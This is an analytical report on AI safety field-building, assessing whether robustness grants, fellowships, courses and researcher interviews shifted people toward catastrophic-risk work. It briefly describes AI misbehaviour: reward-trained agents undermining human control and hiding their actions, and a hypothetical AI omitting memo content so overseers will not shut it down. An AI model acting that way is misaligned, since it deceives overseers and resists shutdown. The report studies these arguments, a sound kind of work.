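Even the coding of one person's research depends on who describes it. When OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment, it wrote that his work "predominantly focuses" on AI safety, alignment and the robustness of classifiers. On his own page, Kolter describes work on several topics in machine learning, including AI safety and robustness, the influence of data on models, and implicit models, a type of network architecture. A coder who relied on the announcement would record a safety researcher, while one who relied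 on Kolter's page would record a machine-learning researcher with a strong interest in safety. OpenAI had an obvious reason to stress safety, since it was announcing a new member of its safety committee. A funder's profile, Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter*, also lists him under a program called Science of Trustworthy AI.

### How the topic moved toward the risk

Robustness research also changed while people were working on it. In the standard experiments of 2021, models labeled images, and the worst result of a failure was usually a wrong label. Companies then released chat models and trained them to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. People who want that help have a strong reason to look for ways around the refusal. A model that still refuses is robust in the same sense as before, but failure can now do more harm, which for the most capable models could include mass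 death.

A specialist in worst-case inputs could therefore end up doing catastrophic-risk work without changing her specialty. Kolter now lists the security of language models among his topics. In Hein's group at Tübingen, one doctoral student studies the robustness of models that handle both images and text, and tests frontier models for OpenAI as a freelancer. These are natural next steps for robustness researchers whatever they think about extinction, because they like to test their ideas on the systems people use, which are now large language models.

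Funders' categories also changed. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) was posted on 28 October 2021, a few months after the last robustness grant in the table. It invited proposals for alignment projects in four research directions, and robustness was not one of them. When the funder took applications in 2025, robustness was among its favored areas.

This can mislead anyone who compares a researcher's work before and after a grant. Suppose a grantee published ten papers in the three years before 2021 and ten in the three years after 2023, all on defending models against hostile inputs. An evaluator who searches for words such as "misuse" and "safeguards" might find them in one early paper and eight late ones, and report a large move toward safety. If she asks what problem each paper solves, she may find that all twenty solve versions of the same one. Both findings would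 be accurate. Comparing the problems is the better way to judge whether the grant changed the researcher's direction, though searching for the words may be the better way to judge whether the research is now useful.

### What personal accounts can show

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, has given an unusually clear account of why he came to worry. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and the committee that Kolter chairs. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment had brought him to see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

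Christiano argued that AI systems able to do all of AI research would improve the next generation of AI systems, which would then do the research better and in greater numbers. He thought full automation could be several months to several years away and called his forecast extremely uncertain. According to Сизов, he also pointed to the recent incidents. Researchers had long thought that agents trained to collect reward could, in theory, undermine human control and hide what they had done. Christiano took the public evidence from the incidents as a sign that this was no longer only theoretical.

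Christiano was an alignment researcher long before 2026 and didn't need a robustness grant to draw him to the problem, so his account shows somebody already committed to it revising how soon it might arrive. His account is relevant here because he attributes the revision to progress in capabilities, which is part of the background trend. If that progress can change the mind of someone who had thought about the problem for years, it can presumably do the same for a robustness researcher who had not.

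*The role of academia in AI Safety* is a post that argues for making AI safety a respected academic field. Its writer recalls feeling "Pascal mugged" on first meeting the case for existential risk. The phrase refers to a philosophers' puzzle in which somebody demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. The writer accepted that existential risk was real but thought that AI safety could be justified without it. One commenter on the post liked the idea of bringing people in without arguing about existential risk, mostly because it would make it easier to convince them of that risk later. Field-builders hope for the same thing, but the commenter did not name anyone with whom it had worked.

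Stories like these can't show what share of robustness researchers came to prioritize catastrophic risk, however many are collected. If five researchers out of 1,000 have published essays on how they came to fear catastrophe, the total number of converts could be five or 500. A researcher who heard the arguments at a workshop, found them unconvincing and went back to image classifiers has little reason to write about it, and a newspaper is unlikely to ask her to. Estimating the share would require defining the group first and then asking everyone in it, including those with nothing interesting to report.

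People who now work on catastrophic risk are also likely to remember the conversations that pointed toward it and forget the ones that pointed elsewhere. They may give the reason they now find most respectable. A researcher who moved to an AI company for the pay, and was persuaded by colleagues a year later, could sincerely remember having moved because of the risk. An account written at the time of the decision is better evidence than one written afterwards, and Christiano's was written at the time.

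### Which research counts

Much of the disagreement about recruitment is about how to judge research. One camp judges it by its content, regardless of what the researcher believes about extinction. On this view, a paper with no useful ideas makes no one safer, even if the researcher who wrote it is convinced of the risk.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this kind of reasoning to argue that a large field with slightly relevant work can contribute as much as a small, fully dedicated one. The community explicitly working to reduce existential risk was small, even compared with a single academic subfield, and ordinary academic safety work overlaps somewhat with the long-term problems. As a hypothetical example, 2,000 researchers who each contribute a twentieth as much as a dedicated specialist would together match 100 specialists.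 The comparison depends on how much less each academic contributes, which the Center for AI Safety has since tried to estimate topic by topic.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, includes questions for researchers about how their work might reduce existential risk and whether it would also speed up general capabilities. A robustness researcher could answer them without having chosen the topic to reduce that risk, and even one who had could discover that the project did little good. The answers should describe a plausible route from the result to a safer world, which readers can check more easily than a motive.

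The other camp doubts that most adjacent research has such a route. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, ranked research areas in 2020 by how much they helped with existential safety. He put out-of-distribution robustness near the bottom, partly because progress there would mostly help companies deploy AI products sooner. Jia's grant covers this kind of topic. If Critch is right, some of the work Open Philanthropy funded to improve safety had little effect on the worst risks, and may even have brought them closer.

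Critch's argument has weakened in one respect. In 2020, robustness mainly made a model easier to sell. Once models can give dangerous help, it also determines whether safeguards work. But his point about deployment still applies in a new form, because a company that trusts its safeguards may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Whether better defenses reduce catastrophic risk overall therefore depends on how much companies rely on them and whether they are as strong as the companies believe.

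*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, gave the skeptics a way to test some of their suspicions with data. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability, and many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. Developers can report safety progress on such a benchmark just by training a bigger model, and research on it may add nothing that would not have happened anyway. A topic can be important even if its usual benchmark is poor, but an evaluator who codes papers by content should not rely on the word "safety" in a benchmark's name. Hendrycks is an author of both this paper and *X-Risk Analysis*, and the two fit together because anyone judging research by its content needs a way to exclude work that only reflects general progress in capability.

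The same disagreement appears in the comments on *The role of academia in AI Safety*. One commenter doubted that an endowed professorship in AI safety would change anything, because the university would let its professors do what they had already planned and add the right words to their CVs. He preferred funding particular projects, which a funder can judge on their merits. Others argued about whether universities were good at solving well-defined problems. One pointed out that much of the progress in understanding the internal mechanisms of neural networks had come from companies, and the post's writer replied that some of the best-known tools for explaining models' decisions had come from universities. Another suggestion was that the safety community should pose the problems, as the ImageNet competition did for image recognition, and leave academics to solve them.

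Under that last proposal, most researchers would not need to change their priorities. People who care about catastrophic risk would write the benchmarks, and everyone else would compete on them for the usual rewards. The proposal's weak point is posing the problems. One commenter warned that solving the concrete problems would not solve alignment if they were too watered down. The case for judging by content is strong for a finished paper but weaker for a career, because a career consists largely of decisions about what to work on next.

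### What publications can reveal

Papers rarely state the motive an evaluator would be looking for, although they are convenient evidence because they are public, dated and numerous, and don't require a questionnaire. In one forum discussion of academic safety groups, a reader who had spent about two hours on papers and websites said he could summarize the work quite quickly but still found it hard to tell why the researchers were doing it. Another participant explained that the motive for a paper is often a mixture of an interesting problem, a particular student's interests and various thoughts about safety, which outsiders can hardly separate.

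An introduction that mentions extinction is not much better evidence of what a researcher believes. Researchers write introductions for reviewers, and what reviewers will accept has changed. A researcher who left existential risk out of her papers in 2018 to avoid ridicule, and included it after 2023 because the subject had become respectable, would look like a convert although her views had stayed the same. A real change of view can also be missed, if someone who has become deeply worried keeps writing about benchmark accuracy because conference reviewers expect it.

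Publications are still good evidence on a narrower question, whether the grantees changed research topics. An evaluator could remove names and dates from papers by the twelve grantees and by similar robustness researchers who received no such grant, then ask several readers to classify the problem each paper addresses. Using one fixed list of problems for the whole period would keep readers from mistaking a change in vocabulary for a change in research. If the grantees moved toward problems such as deceptive models more often than the others did, that would be evidence of a topic shift, although the funder may have picked people who were about to move anyway.

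She would learn more by including the doctoral students the grants supported, whose names usually appear on the papers that acknowledge the funding. A student who leaves the group for a first independent post is less constrained by the supervisor and the old grant when choosing a topic. The first few papers after that are better evidence of what the student thinks is important than anything published under the grant.

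## What follow-ups of safety courses and fellowships found

It is easier for courses and fellowships than for funders to learn what their participants think. They work with people for weeks, can require them to fill in a questionnaire to receive a stipend, and can ask the same question on the first and last days. Several programs have published results, but most of their participants already cared about AI risk when they applied, and the programs asked more about careers than about which problems participants prioritized.

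### ML Safety Scholars

Judged by its syllabus, the ML Safety Scholars program of summer 2022 looks like a good test of recruitment through respectable topics. The Center for AI Safety ran it, mostly for undergraduates. More than half of the scheduled teaching was ordinary machine learning, with two weeks on the basics and three on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Students then had three weeks on ML safety and an optional final project, which extended the program from the planned nine weeks to ten. Woodside, Hendrycks's co-author on the 2022 forum posts, managed the program and wrote a detailed retrospective. He estimated that students spent only about two of the three safety weeks on safety because the deep-learning material was so hard.

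The safety weeks used a course that Hendrycks designed. The Center for AI Safety's *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program* is an online version for people who already know deep learning. It covers the four problems that Hendrycks and colleagues presented to academic readers in 2021.

More than 450 people applied, and the program admitted just over 100. It paid $4,500 to students who finished everything and $4,000 to those who skipped the final project. Among graduates, 47% reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the program. Most said they could not have taken part without the stipend, but only five gave the money as their main reason for joining.

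Apart from the syllabus, little about the program was safety-adjacent. Woodside advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong (a related site where people have long debated AI risk), and through effective altruism groups and courses. The weekly conceptual readings included Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Carlsmith was one of the invited speakers. Woodside's stated goals for the program included helping students understand the importance of AI safety. He later thought he should have assigned more counterarguments.

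Among ML Safety Scholars graduates, 90% had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 66% had read a book on AI safety. Only 34% had taken a machine-learning course at their university, although 48% had taken one online. The program therefore largely taught machine learning to people who already knew about safety, whereas the recruitment strategy that began with the 2015 open letter was meant to introduce safety to people who knew machine learning.

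At the end of the program, Woodside gave the graduates an anonymous survey. To receive their final stipend, they had to confirm on a separate form that they had completed it, and all 63 did. The program made AI safety seem a more important problem to 44 of them and a less important one to one. The other 18 presumably reported no change.

The question behind the 70% figure was loose. It asked about AI safety, which includes much besides catastrophic risk. A graduate who already thought the problem very important and now thought it slightly more so counted the same as one who had arrived indifferent. Graduates also had to remember what they had thought ten weeks earlier, and they were answering the people who had just taught and paid them, though anonymity should have reduced the pressure to please. Some students finished less keen to do safety research than before, which Woodside did not mind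 because many had joined to find out whether it suited them.

The most useful comparison would be between graduates who had read the book and those who had not. Woodside tested whether views of the problem's importance varied with gender, year of study or region, and reported no significant pattern. He also found that students who had completed an AI safety reading group did not differ significantly from others in grades or dropout rates, but he reported no test of whether they differed in how their views changed. Only about six of the 63 graduates had no previous contact with effective altruism or AI safety, which is too few for their answers to show much.

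### The students who dropped out

Another 41 students left before the end, which makes 104 entrants if no one else is missing from the count. Only graduates took the survey, so the program's effect on the views of those who left is unknown. The share of all entrants who came to see AI safety as more important is between about 42% (44 of 104), if none of the 41 did, and about 82% (85 of 104), if all of them did.

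The reasons for leaving help a little in choosing between these figures. Students could give more than one:

| Reason | Students |
|---|---|
| Personal, family or health reasons | 13 |
| Wanted to spend time on other things | 12 |
| Harder or more time-consuming than expected | 8 |
| Had plagiarized | 8 |
| Never submitted the first assignment or got in touch | 4 |
| Work or school | 3 |
| Confusion caused by staff miscommunication | 2 |
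| Unspecified | 6 |

No category covers students who found the case for AI risk unconvincing, though some of the twelve who wanted to do other things may have felt that way. Many students had assumed that the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. Those who left in the first five weeks had seen the weekly readings but not the safety course, so they had less chance to be persuaded. The figure for all entrants is therefore more likely to be near the lower one.

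The 70% figure is the better starting point for predicting how a student who finishes such a course is likely to feel about AI safety. A funder deciding whether to pay for another hundred places needs the percentage for everyone admitted, because the program also spends teaching time on students who drop out.

Woodside wrote that the real test would be to ask the students later what they were doing and how the course had helped, and planned to do so in spring 2023. The Center for AI Safety has since used a model to estimate the program's value, but no such survey appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether the 44 kept their new view for a year or acted on it.

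### Fellowships for people who already accept the aim

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors. It began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The call for its second round described the ideal applicant as someone who already understood the field about as well as a graduate of an introductory alignment course (SERI, 2022). Such an applicant has heard the arguments about catastrophic risk and has probably not been put off by them.

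By 2026, MATS was scoring how applicants prioritized AI risks. Its *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that applicants for the summer round ranked a list of risks, and that each ranking was scored from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference list. MATS wanted to know whether people were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". The score comes closer to measuring priorities than anything in the ML Safety Scholars survey, and it was taken before the fellowship. But applicants want to get in and can guess which risks MATS would like to see at the top. Asking those who became fellows to rank the risks again a year after leaving, when nothing depended on their answers, would show how much their rankings had changed.

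MATS has published mostly job outcomes for its alumni. It followed up 36 scholars who had stayed for a four-month extension in the spring and summer of 2024. They had been selected twice, first for the main program and then for the extension, which required their mentors' endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan. About five months after the extension, half of them answered a survey or gave an interview. MATS reported that 61% were working full-time on AI safety.

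The 61% in full-time safety work is 11 of the 18 alumni who answered. Another 18 did not answer. The share for the whole group would be 31% (11 of 36) if none of them were in full-time safety work and 81% (29 of 36) if all of them were. Alumni who are looking for work or have left the field may be less likely to answer, which would put the true figure below 61%, but busy researchers also ignore surveys. MATS could narrow the range by looking up the alumni's jobs, since most researchers' jobs are easy to find.

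Jobs are also a poor guide to what these scholars prioritized. Three of the 18 had no paid position. In an earlier survey, almost all of the 16 scholars who replied had hoped to join an existing safety organization, and most worried about the competition for few places. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who planned to join a leading AI company and did so, although one took a technical job outside safety at such a company. An unemployed scholar may care more about catastrophic risk than the one who took that job, but would count as a failure if success were measured by employment. Hanna, the robustness researcher who moved to a safety team for the pay, would count as a success.

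A larger survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses. MATS cautions that respondents were probably more engaged and successful than other alumni. Its analysis also gives two different figures for the share working at an AI safety organization. In a table of 106 respondents, the share is between 83% and 100% in each cohort, or about 101 people in total, but the written summary below the table gives it as 50–80% or more. The table may use a looser definition, but the analysis doesn't explain the difference, and neither figure is reliable enough to support a conclusion.

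In the same survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections, 21 with a reference from a mentor, and 13 with individual support from staff. None of these answers is about taking the risk more seriously. The form may not have offered that choice, but its absence fits a program that expects applicants to be persuaded already and helps them find work.

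ARENA, a training program in London, selects for commitment just as openly. Its participants spend four or five weeks learning to study the inner workings of language models, train systems that learn by trial and error, and test models for dangerous abilities. In its report on the round held in January and February 2026, ARENA names two main criteria for choosing participants: technical aptitude and the likelihood that a person will pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. The second matters because the skills it teaches are useful for both. ARENA also advertises in fairly narrow channels to reach people already somewhat familiar with the field. About 370 people applied and 29 took part.

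ARENA asked participants before the first day and again on the last day how confident they were that AI safety was the right field for them. The average rose from 8.3 out of 10 to 8.7. Asking at both points is better than asking people at the end to recall their earlier views, but a group that starts at 8.3 has little room to rise. The question is also about careers, so participants could become more confident because the exercises went well, with no change in the priority they give to the risk of human extinction.

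On the last day of ARENA, 28 of the 29 people were in a hiring process for a technical safety job, applying for such jobs, or planning to apply. The other was already working part-time on alignment and did not intend to go full-time. They reported these plans at the end of an enjoyable month in a building full of safety researchers, and ARENA's report includes no later follow-up on whether they carried them out.

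### The 647 fellows

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the widest look at where fellows end up, covering 647 people from nine fellowships. Of these, 218 attended MATS and the rest attended programs in research, policy or journalism, including 118 from GovAI, which works on AI governance, and 84 from ERA. Clay found that around 80% were working in AI safety. In a recruitment notice for summer 2026, MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security.

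Clay produced his number quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. He told a commenter that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He advises readers to treat the result as directional. The dataset includes some people who were still on a fellowship and so had little chance to leave the field. It also includes only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has gone into banking has less reason to list it than someone applying to safety organizations.

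The missing alumni could make a large difference. If, hypothetically, Clay had found only half of the fellows, and half of those he missed had stayed in AI safety, the share for all fellows would be 65% instead of 80%.

One would also expect high retention from programs that choose people who already want to work in the field. Clay found that only 80 of the 647 fellows, about 12%, had done another safety fellowship beforehand, and took this to suggest that the programs mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. He may be right, although he notes that people are less likely to list the junior programs they attended. But people can also arrive at their first fellowship after years of reading about AI risk, as many of the ML Safety Scholars did. Clay relied on LinkedIn profiles, which don't show what fellows thought about AI risk when they applied, so he couldn't determine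 whether fellowships bring in people who were unconcerned.

In reply to another comment, Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies but outside their explicit safety teams. Whether they count as losses depends on their work and their reasons, but a count of people "in AI" would have grouped them with the rest.

### Researchers from other disciplines

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruited people who were much less likely to have made up their minds. Its first summer fellowship, in 2022, brought in 20 researchers, generally with graduate-level experience, from philosophy, physics, neuroscience, biology, economics and other fields. Each worked for twelve weeks with an alignment researcher on a question close to the fellow's specialty, for $3,000 a month. Many fellows came from outside machine learning,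 but the arrangement resembles recruitment through a nearby topic because they could use the expertise they already had.

The PIBBSS organizers recorded that, before the program, six fellows had negligible exposure to AI risk, ten knew of it but had not encountered the technical discussions, and four had encountered them. A six-week reading group introduced fellows to AI risk before the fellowship began, and the first of two retreats returned to the subject. The topics were familiar, but the program told fellows openly about the risk before they started their projects.

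After the fellowship, the organizers estimated that 11 to 15 of the 20 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They believed it had made a significant difference to 12, largely because many of them had known little about the subject. Some changed research direction or career, and some took jobs or began helping to build the field. Three were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists, and another was organizing a workshop on AI risk at a 2023 conference on artificial life.

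This is the most encouraging evidence from any of the fellowships, because it concerns people who were mostly new to the subject. Writing an introduction for former colleagues takes effort, which suggests more than politeness toward a funder. But the figures are the organizers' impressions of their own program. The organizers don't report how many fellows changed direction, or whether those who did were among the six newcomers or the four who already knew the technical arguments. Before the program, they had taken seriously the concern that people from such varied fields would be less likely to commit to alignment in the long term. They had seen nothing to confirm it but thought it was "largely too early to tell".

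The organizers also said that academic careers pulled fellows back toward their old disciplines. Many fellows aimed for academic papers instead of quick informal write-ups, and career demands could affect how much time they gave the project and which topic they picked. Fellows studying agency or complex systems could work on questions that already interested people in their own disciplines, and needed only slight steering toward the versions that mattered for alignment. About half of those projects gained momentum. Projects about present-day machine learning were harder, and the ones that did well tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

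Fellows who made progress while staying close to their old questions could also easily return to them once the stipend ended. In response, PIBBSS planned to be more careful about accepting people with conflicting career incentives. This should produce more alignment research per fellow, but it would also exclude some of the people whose later choices would show most clearly whether a fellowship can change priorities, since a researcher without such incentives gives up little by staying in alignment research.

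### A course that separated its newcomers

The closest thing to a long follow-up that separates participants by earlier commitment comes from a 2022 online course in AI alignment. BlueDot, which now runs the course, had asked applicants about their experience and career plans. In January 2024 it surveyed the alumni and searched their professional profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. BlueDot's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* counts 123 of the 342 participants (36%) as working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course accepted them.

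Looking people up reduces the problem of non-response, and two years is long enough for a student to finish a degree and choose a job. Only 20 of the 105 additional people had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, either because they planned a different career or because they had no plans. The other 85 already hoped to enter the field, and BlueDot claims mainly to have helped them get there sooner and do better work.

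| Position on applying | Participants | In full-time AI safety work later |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 | 18 |
| Wanted to work on it | not given | 85 |
| Expressed no interest in such a career | not given | 20 |

BlueDot does not report how many participants had no interest in a safety career before the course, so the share of them who entered the field is uncertain. It was one in five if there were 100 such participants and one in ten if there were 200. There were at most 239, because 18 of the 342 participants were already in the field and at least 85 others wanted to be. The share was therefore at least about 8%, provided BlueDot classified everyone correctly.

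BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course. It bases this on their earlier plans, later actions and survey answers, without comparing them with similar people who did not take the course. "Most" of 20 means at least 11, so by BlueDot's estimate the course brought between 3% and 6% of its participants into a field they would not otherwise have entered. That would be a respectable result for a part-time online course, but it is far below the headline figure of 36%.

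Even these 20 may not have been skeptics. They had applied to a course on AI alignment, and a first-year student with no career plans can be very worried about extinction. They may also have come from outside machine learning, and BlueDot's explicit course title would have put off some of the researchers whom a robustness workshop was designed to reach. The more useful figure for that group would be the number of participants who worked in machine learning, doubted the risk at the start and chose to work on it two years later. BlueDot could start that count from the CVs and career plans it collected from applicants.

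## Tests of conversations and readings on machine-learning researchers

A few people have presented the arguments about catastrophic AI risk to researchers who had not signed up to learn about AI safety, and recorded their reactions. These studies are small, and the people who ran them mostly hoped the arguments would persuade the researchers.

### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The other five came through recommendations. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 38. About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

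The invitation looked like one for any paid academic study and did not mention AI safety. It said that Gates was studying how active AI researchers saw AI and the future of the field, and it gave sample questions, such as what they considered the largest benefits and risks. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded, and thought the sample leaned toward friendly people who had time and wanted to talk, help or earn the money. This bias differs from the one in the course data, because worry about AI had not drawn these researchers in. But friendly people may also be more willing to tell an interviewer that the conversation was valuable.

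The interview itself was candid about AI risk. After some general questions, Gates asked the researcher to imagine an AI running a company, told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody yet knows how to turn such wishes into a mathematical objective that captures everything the designers meant. Gates then asked the researcher to assess the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

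The second argument used the same imaginary company. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval for a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them refuse. It can do this even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Gates called this an instrumental incentive and again asked whether the argument was sound and the danger was real.

For each argument, 55 of the 97 researchers said at some point that it was valid. This count is generous, because at least 18 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument also called it invalid at another point in the conversation. Doubters said that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen researchers thought misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.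 Even researchers who firmly called an argument valid showed only that they saw a danger, and their answers don't measure how much weight they gave it.

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested and three were already working on it. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive, to spare them frustration, so 13 of 55 (24%) is probably too high for the whole group. If none of the 42 who gave no answer would have been interested, the share would be 13% (13 of 97).

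Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more about the problem, or have a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Those who said no mostly felt that the problem was not theirs to solve, because their skills and priorities lay elsewhere. Some wanted to see examples of the risk in existing systems, but fewer existed in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

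Interest in alignment research had little to do with accepting the case for it. Among researchers who answered both questions, 24% of those who accepted the alignment argument were potentially interested, compared with 31% of those who did not accept it. Gates later suspected that people thought they were being asked something more practical, whether they were free to take on a related project close to their current work. Some also took "alignment" to mean ethics. It would therefore be wrong to count all of the 13 as worried about catastrophe.

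### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates e-mailed 86 of the interviewees, mainly to ask permission to share their transcripts, and 82 replied. The other 11 interviewees had already agreed to share theirs. Gates's *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) reports that 42 of the 82 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work.

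These figures are high for a single conversation with a stranger, and the 95% response rate is excellent. But the question about beliefs didn't ask which way they had changed, so a researcher who came away less convinced by the case for alignment could truthfully have answered yes. Of the respondents who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else.

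The question about new actions is closer to what field-builders want to know, though Gates did not know what most of the twelve had done. Their earlier answers about working on alignment make the result harder to interpret:

| Answer in the interview about working on alignment | Replied to the follow-up | Reported a new action at work |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially interested | 11 | 0 |
| Already working on it | 2 | 0 |
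| No | 28 | 7 |
| Not asked, or no clear answer | 41 | 5 |

None of the 11 who had expressed interest reported doing anything new. If they had been as likely to act as those who said no, about three would have done so, and the chance of seeing none would have been roughly 4%. With so many comparisons in the data, a few results this unlikely will occur by chance. Still, the table gives a reason not to treat "I might be interested" as a forecast. Many of the actions may also have been small ones that a researcher could take without changing topic, such as raising the subject with a colleague.

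The 15% applies only to people who agreed to talk. Suppose an organizer sent 1,000 such invitations and 50 researchers accepted, the upper end of the response Gates remembered. If 15% of those 50 later reported a new action, that would be seven or eight people, less than 1% of those invited. That could still be worthwhile if the actions were important, but the data can't show whether they were.

Gates and Maheen Shermohammed, who carried out the quantitative analysis, acknowledged two large weaknesses in the method. Gates chose which questions to ask partly by judging how interested the interviewee seemed. One person, who was not blinded, labeled most of the answers, and Gates did not check every label. The study also had no comparison group, so the background trend may explain some of the changes that interviewees reported.

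### Who was receptive

Gates then asked whether a researcher's field, seniority or earlier opinions could predict how such a conversation would go. After more than 40 hours with the data, Gates gave up on publishing the full reasoning and released a list of conclusions with many warnings.

The results most relevant to recruitment through nearby topics come from 17 researchers whose profiles listed robustness, adversarial learning, privacy, fairness, interpretability or similar subjects. Of these, 82% accepted the alignment argument and 71% accepted the instrumental-incentives argument, compared with 43% and 53% among the 19 researchers in computer vision. If people who already work on the reliability of AI are easier to persuade that advanced AI could be dangerous, recruiting through these topics was a sensible way for field-builders to start.

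The group also included people working on long-term AI safety, who were already convinced. Gates considered the results by field too chaotic to trust. A second grouping, based on how interviewees described their own work, had six people in near-term safety, and five of them accepted each argument. None of them expected AI to be able to replace all human jobs within 50 years. A robustness researcher may agree that such AI would be dangerous and still see no reason to work on that danger now. Selection is also a problem, since someone who expects AI systems to fail in bad ways has a reason to take up robustness.

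Interest in alignment research was greater among people who expected advanced AI sooner, and nobody who said only that it would never arrive expressed interest. Among those who answered the question about working on alignment, 37% of people who had previously heard of AI safety were interested or already working on it, compared with 10% of those who hadn't heard of it.

Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments. The correlation between acceptance and a university's rank number, where lower is better, was −0.37. Researchers who accepted the arguments also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Gates tested many such pairs without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. Still, they count against the idea that only marginal researchers take the risk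 seriously.

None of this helped Gates predict who would report a lasting change. The best indicator was people's answer when asked at the end of the interview whether they had changed their mind. Of the 58 researchers with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, and they were more likely to report a lasting effect months later. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their mind, so 24 of 58 overstates how many interviewees did.

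Gates concluded that anyone presenting the risk arguments should bring concrete projects related to the researcher's current work. This is part of the case for recruiting through safety-adjacent topics, but organizers can still be open about the reason for the work. For example, an organizer can tell a specialist in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, that badly specified rewards might one day lead to catastrophe, and then offer her a small problem about rewards to start on.

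Gates had planned to use the name Arkose for an organization that would continue this outreach. Arkose held one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, and reported that 78% of them said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. While seeking funding, it gave the response rate behind a similar figure. Only 52% of the people it called had filled in the feedback form, and 79% of those reported an acceleration, so about 41% of all the people called are known to have said so. The word "accelerated" also suggests that some were already moving toward AI safety. Arkose considered it a great outcome to bring a professor's involvement forward by one to three months. It sent a second form after six months and said that people had taken concrete actions, but it kept part of its impact analysis private. It closed for lack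 of funding.

### What researchers liked to read

Gates and a collaborator, Collin Burns, also tested introductions to AI safety on researchers who had published at one of three large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR) in 2021. The introductions were eight texts and talks in a survey that took about five hours, and 28 people completed it. They all went through the introductions in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

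A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked first. In it, he argues that AI systems can change in kind as they grow. A talk by Gates about the 97 interviews ranked next, along with an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, urging his colleagues to engage with safety. Pieces by John Schulman, a machine-learning researcher, and Stuart Russell followed. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning ranked second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. People in the effective altruism community tend to admire both.

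In their comments, the researchers asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns concluded that the safety community's favorite introductions might not work well for this audience, and that short technical ones by machine-learning researchers would be particularly useful.

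The ranking can't show which feature of a text made the difference, because the texts differed in author, length, style and subject. One reader of the results suggested keeping the texts and swapping the authors' names to find out how much of the dislike was due to the authors' status. Gates's talk did well even though Gates is not a machine-learning researcher, perhaps because it described what people like the participants thought. The participants also knew who was running the survey and had not yet been paid. Gates doubted that this affected their answers much, since they criticized the material freely.

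A more serious objection is that the ratings measured approval, and people readily approve of a text that makes only modest claims. Steinhardt's posts made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment. A reader on LessWrong guessed that a typical researcher would read them and continue her career unaffected. Someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real research field and hear the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Another reader pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk in it might have been rated highest.

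The ratings don't show how many researchers each text persuaded to change their plans or how many it put off for good, and a field-builder would need both numbers to choose between texts. For example, all 28 researchers could give one text a 6 without any of them changing plans. A second text could irritate 25 of them, who give it a 2, but persuade the other three, who give it a 7, to change what they work on. The second text would average only about 2.5, but a field-builder who wants priority shifts should prefer it unless the irritated 25 would refuse to listen the next time.

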